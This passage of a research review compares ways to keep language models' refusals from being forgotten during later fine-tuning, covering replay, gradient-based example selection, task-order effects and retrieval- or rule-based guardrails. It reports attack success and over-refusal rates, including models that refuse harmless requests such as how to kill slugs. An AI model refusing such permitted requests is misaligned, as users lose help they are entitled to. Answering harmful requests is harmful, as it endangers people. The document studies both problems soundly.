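| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| **Llama**, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
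| Copying | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Supplied answers cut Mistral's attack success rate by 51.1 points from the original model's level but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench by 53.4 points. Copying cut attack success by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. On these measures, both methods raised over-refusal by about one point for each point they cut from attack success, and copying changed the model less.

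Copying looks better when compared with fine-tuning without replay, which is what an operator would otherwise do. Relative to that baseline, copying cut Mistral's attack success rate by 22.9 points and added 14.2 points of over-refusal, while supplied answers cut attack success by 68.6 points and added 62.5 points of over-refusal. An operator who mainly wants to avoid new damage might prefer copying, but Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests after training with it.

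On Llama, copying did slightly better than the original on both attack success and XSTest. Supplied answers reduced attack success by a further 3.7 points but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 4.5% to 24.9%, a poor trade-off for most uses. Neither method reduced Llama's over-refusal on the hard test. Training without replay reduced it from 72.4% to 11.1%, but only by making the model more willing to answer harmful requests too.

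These over-refusal rates apply to requests chosen because they sound harmful, so they don't mean that Mistral would refuse two-thirds of ordinary questions. The choice of stored examples may also have made over-refusal worse. The harmful prompts in the buffer were direct requests, while the harmless ones imitated jailbreaks. The buffer therefore lacked direct, harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill slugs, and the over-refusal tests contain similar requests.

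Changing the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the replay buffer somewhat reduced over-refusal, but more attacks succeeded. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral in two of the task orders with both replay terms switched on and a buffer of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. In one order, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% and attack success rose from 6.7% to 7.9%.

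The same trade-off appeared with Safe LoRA, which uses no stored prompts and instead edits the weight changes after training so that they fit better with the original safety training. On Llama, it reduced attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, attack success was slightly higher with the same setting than with no protection. A stricter setting reduced it to about the original level in one order.

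An operator who checks only the new tasks would miss all of this. Mistral's final score for writing code was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions, and the other task scores were also similar. Measurements inside the model can't reliably replace testing its replies. Earlier research had linked refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activations. Copying preserved that direction in Mistral almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.976 to the original. The model trained on supplied answers was far less likely to give harmful replies, even though its similarity was only 0.718.

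The main pattern held when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds. It also held in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, though that model's attack success rate started at only 2.1%. Automated judges produced all the scores, and no human checked them for errors. The harmful requests were not adapted to the updated models.

### Protecting refusals during one user's training

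Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have the same problem, and they also don't choose the data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested six continual learning methods in this setting. They first gave pretrained models safety training on 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones that resemble them. They then fine-tuned each model on one user's task: 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 coding exercises.

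Three of the methods work without stored examples during the user's training:

- Weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that were important for safety training.
- Learning without forgetting trains the model to keep its earlier internal representations of the user's own examples.
- MagMax combines the changes from safety training and the user's task, keeping the larger change for each weight.

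The other three methods use a buffer of harmful prompts equal in size to 5% of the user's data (250 or 500 examples). One is copying, as in the study of Mistral and Llama. A-GEM removes the part of a weight change that would increase the error on the stored prompts. Refresh learning replays the stored refusals and adds a brief unlearning step before each update to stop the model from memorising them.

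These are the results for Llama-2-7B when the user's data contained nothing harmful. Attack success is an average over three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Attack success: maths | Reviews | Code | Task score: maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 95.4% | 20.7% |
| Weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 92.2% | 8.5% |
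| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 90.4% | 14.6% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 94.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 95.4% | 20.7% |
| Copying | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 94.4% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 87.3% | 20.1% |

All three methods with a buffer kept attack success below 2%. Weight consolidation did much worse on maths, and on code it prevented the model from learning much of the task.

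Copying worked far better here than it did for Mistral, where it left attack success at 46.7%. The main reason is probably the choice of model to copy. Alssum and colleagues copied a model fresh from safety training, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado copied one that already answered half of the harmful requests. Training on one task instead of three may also have helped.

Alssum and colleagues then made 10% of the user's data harmful. Without protection, attack success rose to between 77% and 87%, while copying kept it between 1.7% and 5.9%. They compared this with three existing defences:

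- SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the user's data, allowed 5.8% to 7.2%.
- Lisa, which alternates between safety data and the user's data, allowed 1.2% to 6.6%.
- Safe LoRA allowed 24.4% to 72.4%.

Copying and Lisa were therefore about equally safe at this level, although copying gave better results on maths and code. When 30% of the maths data was harmful, copying was more clearly the safer method, with attacks succeeding 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for Lisa.

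Learning without forgetting also seemed to work with 10% harmful data. However, its reported attack success rates on the three tasks match those for clean data to one decimal place. That would be a surprising coincidence, so one set of figures may be a copying error. With 20% harmful data, the attack success rate on maths jumped to 55.6%.

Over-refusal is harder to judge because Alssum and colleagues report it only for models trained on the partly harmful data. Averaged over three tests, it was about 1% without protection, 9% to 16% with copying and 9% to 24% with Lisa. They don't give a figure for the model before the user's training, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal came from the original safety training.

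### Leaving out the most damaging examples

Replay requires stored safety data, which a company that adapts someone else's model may not have. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead leave out some of the new task's examples, which they select using each example's gradient. The gradient measures how the model's error on that example would change as each weight changes. Training on an example with a larger gradient changes the weights more.

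For each batch of examples, the method has three steps:

1. Calculate the model's error on every example, and discard those more than one standard deviation from the batch's average. About 68% remain.
2. Calculate the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train only on those whose gradients are closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

Bach and colleagues first tested the idea by fine-tuning models on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instructions, selected in different ways. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning. They succeeded 18.4% of the time after fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after a random selection and 5.8% after the examples with gradients closest to the median.

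The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, not dangerous subjects. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group. Chat models tend to write longer replies, so training one to give a one-word answer requires a large change to the model. Bach and colleagues suggest that such changes also pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

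In the main experiment, three models learned four harmless tasks in sequence: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the four stages and three random seeds:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
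| Weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

O-LoRA reduces interference by confining each task's weight changes to separate directions. Selecting medium gradients did better than O-LoRA on all three models, though only slightly on Qwen3. Compared with standard fine-tuning, average task performance was 1.8 points higher on Qwen2.5, 3.9 points higher on Qwen3 and about the same on Llama. Selecting the smallest gradients was safer still, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with medium gradients.

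Some of the improvement came just from training on fewer examples. On Llama and Qwen3, selecting examples at random reduced attack success nearly half as much as selecting those with medium gradients. The rest of the improvement came from choosing by gradient, which adds about 51% overhead to training.

The explanation based on short answers doesn't fit every result. In Alssum and colleagues' study, training on film review classification, the task with the shortest answers, raised attack success the least, to 6.2%. This may be because a model trained to reply with a single word has little room to write anything harmful, even if it no longer tends to refuse. The two results also came from different training settings, so they may not conflict.

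Bach and colleagues' main evaluation covers harmful replies, truthfulness and common-sense reasoning, but not over-refusal, even though they first trained on general instructions to reduce it. It therefore isn't clear whether their method preserved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just a general tendency to refuse.

### What the three studies hold fixed

The three sets of results can't be ranked against each other, because each study varies a different part of the update.

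| | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Alssum and colleagues | Bach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Released chat models | Pretrained models given new safety training | Released chat models |
| Later training | Three harmless tasks | One task, clean or partly harmful | Four harmless tasks |
| Stored safety examples | 500 | 250 or 500 | None |
| What varies | What the model learns from the stored examples | The protection method | Which task examples the model trains on |
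| Over-refusal | Measured before the first task and after the last | Measured only after partly harmful training | Not in the main evaluation |

All three keep the definition of harm fixed. After a rule change, the forum could rewrite the supplied answers, much as it could relabel stored posts for its filter. To use copying, it would first need a model that already follows the new rule.

### Few studies add one harm after another

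Most studies of this problem train a model on harmless tasks after its safety training has finished. *SafeAnchor* (2026), for example, does this with a sequence of subject areas. These studies show how well existing refusals survive, but not whether a language model can learn to avoid a new kind of harm without forgetting how to avoid earlier ones. Omrani and colleagues tested that for filters with 26 kinds of abuse, but very little comparable work exists on language models. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly train a model against newly found attacks, restarting from the original model each time to limit forgetting. However, these attacks are new ways to request the same kinds of harm.

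One small exception is an experiment by Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) in *Patching LLMs Like Software*. They left the weights of Llama-2-7B unchanged and trained a short prefix, a set of numbers that the model processes before each prompt. The prefix learned to reduce toxic text first, then gender bias, and finally harmful answers to dangerous requests.

A prefix trained only on toxicity reduced the toxic rate from 100% to 43% on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. After two later stages of training, on gender bias and dangerous requests, the rate rose back to 85%. By then, the main measure of gender bias had fallen from 0.66 to 0.18, and the share of safe replies to dangerous requests had risen from 10% to 94%. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests therefore did not keep it from writing toxic text, even though avoiding toxic text is also a safety goal.

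Arif and colleagues also tried freezing each prefix and adding a new one for the next harm. The toxic rate was even higher, at 93%, probably because the later prefixes changed how the model responded to the first. Averaging three separately trained prefixes removed almost all the benefit. The toxic rate was 99%, and the model replied safely to only 8% of dangerous requests.

This result comes from one training sequence on an old model. A prefix also has far fewer trainable parameters than the full model, so training all the weights might cause less forgetting. Arif and colleagues also describe a version with replay, but it's unclear whether the sequentially trained prefix in their three-stage results used it.

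## Does the order in which harms are learned matter?

Arif and colleagues trained their prefix on toxicity, gender bias and dangerous requests only in that order. A different order might have made the prefix better at avoiding toxic text and worse at refusing dangerous requests. Order can matter even when the rules don't contradict each other, and a model with two weights is enough to show why.

### Two rules and two weights

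Suppose the forum's filter checks whether a post contains a certain slur, and whether the slur is inside a quotation that condemns it. A post with the slur alone is (1, 0), and a post that quotes and condemns it is (1, 1). The filter computes

score = w₁ × slur + w₂ × condemning quotation.

Under rule A, the slur alone should score 1. Under rule B, the slur in a condemning quotation should score 0. Both weights start at zero, and each round of training makes the smallest change that fits the new rule exactly.

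If the filter learns rule A first, its weights become (1, 0). Rule B then requires the two weights to add up to 0, and the smallest change that achieves this subtracts 0.5 from each, giving (0.5, −0.5). This lowers the score for the slur alone from 1 to 0.5.

If the filter learns rule B first, its weights stay at zero, because they already give the quotation a score of 0. Learning rule A then moves the weights to (1, 0), so the condemning quotation scores 1, as if it were abuse.

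| Training | Final weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, then A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both sequences, the filter fits the last rule perfectly and all the error falls on the earlier one. The better order also depends on the starting weights. A filter that started at (2, 0), and so scored the slur too high, would reach (1, −1) by learning rule B first, and learning rule A would then leave the weights unchanged.

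### Which order the theory favours

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, extend this kind of calculation to any number of tasks. They describe the tasks with two tables, one for how similar their inputs are and one for how similar their correct outputs are. Averaged over random tasks with those similarities, a linear model's total error after the last task is approximately

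error = ‖ S_out^½ ( I − (I + U)⁻¹ S_in ) ‖².

S_in and S_out are the two tables, with tasks listed in training order. I is the identity matrix, U is the part of S_in above the diagonal, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. Order matters because U contains each task's similarity to the tasks that come after it. (With only two tasks, swapping them leaves both tables unchanged, so the average error is the same. The slur example behaves differently because rule B required nothing of a filter that started at zero.)

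Suppose the forum wants to teach its filter three kinds of insult. Religious and sexist insults have nothing in common (a similarity of 0), while general insults have a similarity of 0.5 to each. The correct output is the same for all three. The formula then gives these errors:

| Position of general insults | Total error |
|---|---|
| Last | 0 |
| Middle | 0.20 |
| First | 0.25 |

When general insults come last, the filter has already learned half of what it needs from religious insults and half from sexist ones, so it scores general insults correctly without further training. When general insults come first, each of the two later rounds adds 0.25 to their score, which ends at 1.5 instead of 1. Putting general insults last gives an error of exactly zero only when the similarity is 0.5.

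Li and Hiratani derive two general rules:

- Train on the least typical tasks first and the most typical last, where a typical task is one that resembles many of the others.
- Put dissimilar tasks next to each other.

Both rules improved results on three sets of image classification tasks. But in simulations, the typical-last rule beat a random order only when the tasks were fairly similar on average. The rules can also conflict. Training on general insults first puts the two dissimilar kinds of insult next to each other but gives the largest error of the three orders.

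Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, reached similar conclusions with a different linear model. In their analysis, each task has its own ideal weights, and two tasks are dissimilar if those weights are far apart. More recent tasks have more influence on the final model's weights. For instance, if the model has twice as many weights as there are examples per task, each task has twice the influence of the one before it. It therefore helps if the last task's ideal weights are close to those of the other tasks. Lin and colleagues assume that every task draws its input features from the same normal distribution, which is unrealistic for abuse, since fraud and insults use different words.

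Experiments with neural networks weakly support the advice about neighbouring tasks. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, found less forgetting when neighbouring tasks were dissimilar, the opposite of what they expected. In five comparisons on artificial and real images, average forgetting was 0.035 to 0.105 lower (on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy) for orders that jumped between dissimilar tasks than for orders that moved between similar ones. However, the dissimilar orders did significantly better than a random order in only one of the five comparisons.

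*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) explains why large jumps can help. Each smallest-change step reduces the squared distance to the joint solution by the square of the step's length. In the slur example, the model starts at a squared distance of 2 from the joint solution (1, −1). Learning A and then B reduces this by 1 and then 0.5, leaving 0.5. Learning B and then A reduces it by 0 and then 1, leaving 1.

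A greedy order always picks the task that would move the weights furthest, or the one with the largest current error. Either version would start with rule A. In simulations and on image tasks, Tsipory and colleagues found that greedy orders beat random ones, and that estimating the errors from 1% of the data worked about as well. But they also constructed sets of tasks on which a single greedy pass leaves a large error no matter how many tasks there are, which can't happen with random orders. Letting the model return to earlier tasks or mixing greedy and random choices solves this.

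Tsipory and colleagues assume that one set of weights can fit every task. This is true of the slur rules, and probably of most new kinds of harm, but not after a definition change. The filter then follows whichever label it learned last, so the current rule has to come last in training.

### Three orders of 26 kinds of abuse

Omrani and colleagues are the only ones here who varied the order of the harms themselves. They repeated their 26-task experiment with two other orders. One kept the datasets in order of publication but reshuffled the labels within each, and the other was completely random. The final AUC scores, averaged over all the tasks, were:

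| Training | Original order | Reshuffled labels | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential adapters | 0.518 | 0.765 | 0.678 |
| Sequential generator | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.712 |
| Weight consolidation | 0.676 | 0.751 | 0.657 |
| Regularised generator | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.786 |

Reshuffling the labels while keeping the datasets in the same sequence raised the unprotected adapters' score by 0.247. Their average score just after they learned each task stayed between 0.882 and 0.886 in all three orders, so the order changed what the filter retained but had little effect on how well it first learned each task.

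Omrani and colleagues conclude that the order of labels didn't affect how the methods ranked. This holds for the regularised generator, which came first in all three orders, but not for weight consolidation, which beat the unprotected generator by 0.059 in the original order and did worse than it in the other two. Testing only one order could have led to the wrong conclusion about whether weight consolidation helps.

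Changing the order hardly affected the regularised generator's average score, but it did affect the scores on individual harms. The generator scored 0.945 on hateful tweets when it learned them last and 0.774 when it learned them near the start of the random order. Its score for abuse aimed at people's affiliations fell from 0.846 to 0.643, while its score for hostile comments rose from 0.722 to 0.789.

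Order also affected how well the models learned further kinds of abuse from 16 examples of each. The unprotected adapters scored 0.765 after the original order. After the random order they scored 0.832, higher than the regularised generator's 0.809. Omrani and colleagues suggest that the tasks at the end of the random order may have helped.

### The last task and the rest of the order

With language models, most of the evidence concerns the order of harmless tasks after safety training. This table gives the final attack success rates that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured without replay in each of their six task orders:

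| Order | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Questions, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Code, summaries, questions | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 74.6% | 52.1% |

The rate depends a lot on task order, varying by 18.3 points across orders for Mistral and 32.5 for Llama. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado attribute much of this to the last task. On Llama, the two orders ending with questions have the highest rates, followed by the two ending with summaries and then the two ending with code. If the last task had no effect, a separation this clean would happen by chance about 1 time in 15.

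On Mistral, the first task predicts the result at least as well as the last task does. The two orders that begin with questions ended at 57.9% and 62.5%, and all the others ended at 67.1% or more. Those two orders have different last tasks, so the last task can't fully explain the results.

The change in each round helps separate the two effects. A final round of code training lowered attack success in all four cases, by 8.7 and 15.0 points on Mistral and by 2.5 and 14.2 on Llama. A first round of code training raised it by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. The effect of training on code therefore depends on what came before. One possible reason is that a model just trained on code answers some harmful requests with useless code, which would make it look safer without restoring its refusals.

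Random variation between runs is too small to explain these differences. In the one order that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated, the final rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. With a second seed on Mistral, orders that ended with questions still had the highest average rate (74.8%) and those that ended with code the lowest (66.9%). The gap was 8 points, compared with 13 for the original seed.

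Bach and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B in two additional orders. All three orders start with general instructions, and these are the attack success rates:

| Training | Maths, medical, reading (original) | Medical, maths, reading | Reading, medical, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 31.9% | 7.8% | 15.5% |
| Weight consolidation | 40.2% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| O-LoRA | 23.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
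| Medium gradients | 18.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Selecting examples with medium gradients ranked first in every task order. But swapping maths and medical questions lowered the rates by 17 to 25 points, about as much as the difference between the best and worst methods in the original order. Both of those orders end with reading comprehension, so the last task doesn't explain the drop. These comparisons call for some caution because the original figures average four stages that differed widely, and the reordered results have no error margins. Bach and colleagues also left standard fine-tuning out of the reordered runs.

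In *SafeAnchor*, by contrast, order made little difference. The paper trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding tasks in all six orders, with five seeds for each. With ordinary fine-tuning, the final safety score (higher is safer) was always between 40.5 and 44.9, and seeds within one order varied by about 2 points. The paper's proposed method kept the score between 83.9 and 85.2. Order may have mattered less because these tasks were more alike than Python, German summaries and science questions, but nobody has tested that explanation.

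### Safety training first or last

Developers can often choose whether safety training comes before or after other training. Ung, Sun and colleagues compared the two orders on a pretrained Llama-2-7B in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024). They paired each of three safety tasks with each of three ordinary question-answering tasks, using the same number of examples for every task and three random seeds. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well after someone objects to an unsafe remark.

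In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the safety task when it came first than of the ordinary task when that came first. The average loss of accuracy was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for ordinary ones. The losses were very uneven:

| Safety task learned first | Then science questions | Then common-sense questions | Then yes-or-no common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxicity | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
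| Avoiding stereotypes | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| Responding to objections | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The largest losses came when the two tasks had similar answer formats. Performance fell most after training on yes-or-no questions for toxicity recognition, which has two possible answers, and after training on other multiple-choice questions for the stereotype task, which is also multiple choice. This fits the advice to keep neighbouring tasks dissimilar, although Ung and colleagues did not set out to test it.

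Another possible explanation for the forgetting is how sharply a task's error rises when the weights move away from their trained values. The error rose more sharply for two of the three safety tasks than for the ordinary ones, and tasks with a sharper rise were forgotten more. Forgetting also depends on how much the weights change in later training. A lower learning rate in the second round reduced forgetting, but may also have slowed learning of the new task.

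The damage also differed between targeted groups. After the model learned to recognise toxicity and then moved on to another task, its accuracy fell by up to 10 points more on statements about one group than on average. Statements about Muslims were the worst affected.

These results support putting safety training last, but a company that releases an open model can't make its customers do that. The tasks also test recognition and polite replies more than refusals, so they don't show how much a later round of refusal training would recover.

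### How few orders researchers have tried

| Study | Tasks in sequence | Possible orders | Orders tried | Seeds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omrani and colleagues | 26 | About 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 | Not reported |
| Bach and colleagues | 4 | 24 | 3 | 3 for the original; not reported for the others |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 for one order; mostly 1 for the rest |
| *SafeAnchor* | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
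| Ung and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Three orders are enough to show that order can matter, but not to estimate a typical result or find a good order. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) used 50 random sequences for each type of data, and final performance varied widely between them. Running 50 random orders of Omrani and colleagues' 26 tasks would take around 25 days of computing, at about 12 hours a run.

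None of the five studies ordered its tasks by measured similarity. The advice to put typical tasks last is therefore based on results from linear models and image classification, and it is still only a hypothesis for abuse.

### When events set the order

Operators rarely choose which harm appears next. If a wave of fraud reaches the forum in May and members start posting home addresses in June, the filter has to learn to detect fraud first. Operators can still limit how much the order matters.

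If two new harms appear within a few days of each other, the forum can batch them, training the filter on both together so that neither comes first. In the slur example, this reduces the error to zero. But the filter keeps missing the first harm while the forum waits for examples of the second, so batching suits mild or rare harms better than urgent ones.

Li and Hiratani suggest postponing a task that arrives at a bad time. Delaying the fraud update would let fraud through, but the forum could safely postpone its chatbot's training on pruning until just before the next round of safety training. If several updates are waiting, the forum can test the current filter on a small sample of each and start with the one the filter handles worst. Tsipory and colleagues' failure cases are a reason to go back over the earlier updates afterwards.

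Replaying old rules makes their original order matter less. In the slur example, a second pass through A and B reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.06, and one through B and A reduces it from 1 to 0.25. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed stored prompts with both supplied answers and copying, the range of attack success across the six orders shrank from 18.3 points to 2.6 on Mistral and from 32.5 to 1.3 on Llama. Over-refusal still depended on the order, with Mistral refusing between 56.0% and 67.8% of harmless requests on the hard section of OR-Bench.

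Joint training makes the order of updates irrelevant if the forum has kept its examples and corrects the old labels first. Suppose a revised rule changes a post's correct score from 1 to 0, but the training data still contains equal numbers of old and new labels for it. Joint training that minimizes squared error gives the post a score of 0.5, which is wrong under both rules, whereas sequential training with the new label last would give it 0.

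## Can mitigation be updated without retraining the model?

Some systems try to avoid forgetting by leaving the model's weights unchanged and keeping new information in a separate store of examples or rules, which the model consults as it works. Classifiers that read a written policy do this with a single document. The forum could add fraud posts to such a store in May and posts with home addresses in June without changing the model. To catch both, the system would still have to find the right entries and use them.

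### Two stores of comments

*GOODTRIEVER* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of continual toxicity mitigation in text generation. As a language model writes, the Goodtriever system makes it more likely to choose words that followed similar text in a store of non-toxic comments, and less likely to choose words that followed similar text in a store of toxic ones.

To build the stores, Goodtriever runs the language model over every comment. At each word, it saves the model's internal representation of the text so far, which is a list of numbers, together with the word that came next. A 20-word comment therefore becomes about 20 entries. When the model writes something new, Goodtriever takes four steps for each word:

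1. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and calculates its ordinary score, z, for every possible next word.
2. Goodtriever finds the 1,024 entries in each store whose numbers are closest to these.
3. Each of these neighbours votes for the word that followed it, and closer neighbours get more weight. The votes give every word a toxic score and a non-toxic score.
4. The word's new score is z + α(z_nontoxic − z_toxic), where α sets how strongly the stores affect the result.

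Suppose the forum's chatbot is choosing between a slur and a neutral word, which it considers equally likely, and α is 1:

| Word | Model's score | Non-toxic store | Toxic store | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Neutral word | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Without the stores, each word has a probability of 50%. With them, the slur's probability is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e¹), or about 5%. Pozzobon and colleagues usually set α to 2, which would reduce it to about 0.2%. But the stores can't always outweigh the model's original score. If that score were 4 for the slur and α were 1, the slur's probability would only fall from 98% to 73%.

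In the main test, GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each. Perspective API rated every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The expected maximum toxicity, which is the average of each prompt's highest rating, fell from 0.39 to 0.22 with Goodtriever. An earlier method, DExperts, reached 0.21 with the same formula, but it gets the toxic and non-toxic scores from two fine-tuned copies of the model.

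### Adding five domains in turn

For the continual test, Pozzobon and colleagues sorted toxic comments by subject into five domains of 1,284 to 2,389 comments each. They added one domain at a time to the toxic store and kept the non-toxic store fixed at 50,000 sentences. For comparison, they trained DExperts either on each new domain in turn or on all the domains so far. The prompts were 200 toxic comments from each domain, so the model's toxicity started higher than in the main test. These are the scores after the last domain (lower is better):

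| Method | Politics | Muslims | Race | LGBTQ | Christians | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Goodtriever | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Joint training | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Goodtriever achieved nearly nine-tenths of the reduction that joint training did, without training on any of the five domains. The sequentially fine-tuned model achieved about two-thirds and did not improve as it learned more domains.

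Catastrophic forgetting, which Pozzobon and colleagues blame for that failure, can't fully explain it. The sequentially fine-tuned model ended 0.08 or 0.09 behind the jointly trained one on every domain, including the last one it was trained on. Training on more data at once may also have helped the joint model, since toxic comments about one group can help a model recognise toxic comments about another.

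### How much the stores need to hold

Goodtriever's full stores contain about 9.4 million toxic tokens and 41.7 million non-toxic ones, but much smaller stores also reduced toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues combined toxic stores of 10,000 to 10 million tokens with non-toxic stores of 500,000 to 40 million, and no combination had a toxicity score above 0.26. The lowest score, 0.19, came from 1 million toxic and 10 million non-toxic tokens. These tests used only 100 prompts, so small differences in score between sizes mean little.

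Size had a clearer effect on the quality of the writing. The output became repetitive with fewer than 500,000 toxic tokens, and less fluent with a large toxic store and a small non-toxic one. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, was 98 with 10 million toxic and 500,000 non-toxic tokens. It dropped to 29 when the non-toxic store grew to 40 million. The forum would therefore need to add harmless posts along with abusive ones to keep the output fluent.

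Automatic labels seemed to work as well as human ones. Toxicity was 0.18 with a store of about 600,000 toxic and 900,000 non-toxic tokens labelled by Perspective, compared with 0.22 with human-labelled stores of similar size. But Perspective also scored the toxicity of the results, which favours stores built from its own labels.

All of these results come from GPT-2-era models. Pozzobon and colleagues also tested two other families, Pythia and OPT, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Toxicity fell by 24% to 48%, with no clear trend by model size. These models simply continue a text, and Perspective rates how toxic the wording is, so the results don't show whether two stores of comments could stop a current chatbot from politely explaining how to poison a dog.

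### Rules from user reports

Newer systems store information that is more general than individual comments. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns user reports into written rules for a guardrail whose weights never change. The guardrail allows or refuses each action an AI agent tries to take on a user's behalf, such as reading a file or sending a message.

At the end of each day, a larger model reads the reported mistakes and writes up to three general rules. If members report that the forum's guardrail keeps blocking questions about killing slugs, LiSA might write a rule that allows questions about garden pests. The guardrail would then receive that rule with the next question about pests.

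That rule might also let through a question about poisoning a neighbour's dog if the member calls the dog a pest. LiSA therefore looks for groups of similar reports with different correct answers and writes narrower rules for each answer that list the details separating the cases. Here, one rule would allow advice about slugs and the other would block advice about poisoning pets.

A general rule based on one report could easily be wrong, so LiSA requires more evidence before using it. It counts the reports that support the rule, s, and those that contradict it, c, and represents the rule's unknown accuracy by a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. It uses the rule only if the accuracy has at least a 95% chance of exceeding 0.55. With no contradicting reports, the accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), which is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.607 after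 five, so the rule needs five. With one contradicting report, it needs about seven.

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use, with 50 or 60 decisions a day, on three sets of privacy and safety decisions. The table gives the final macro-F1 on separate test cases, averaged over the three sets, when some of the reports had the wrong label:

| Method | What it stores | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
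|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | A safety checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | General rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | General and narrow rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules helped more than past cases when every report was right, but performance with them fell more when reports were wrong. A wrongly labelled case misleads the guardrail only about similar cases, whereas a bad rule can affect many decisions. LiSA's evidence threshold limits this damage. Without it, LiSA would have scored 0.854 with 20% of labels wrong. With correct labels, the threshold made almost no difference to the average score. The narrow rules mattered more, since removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931.

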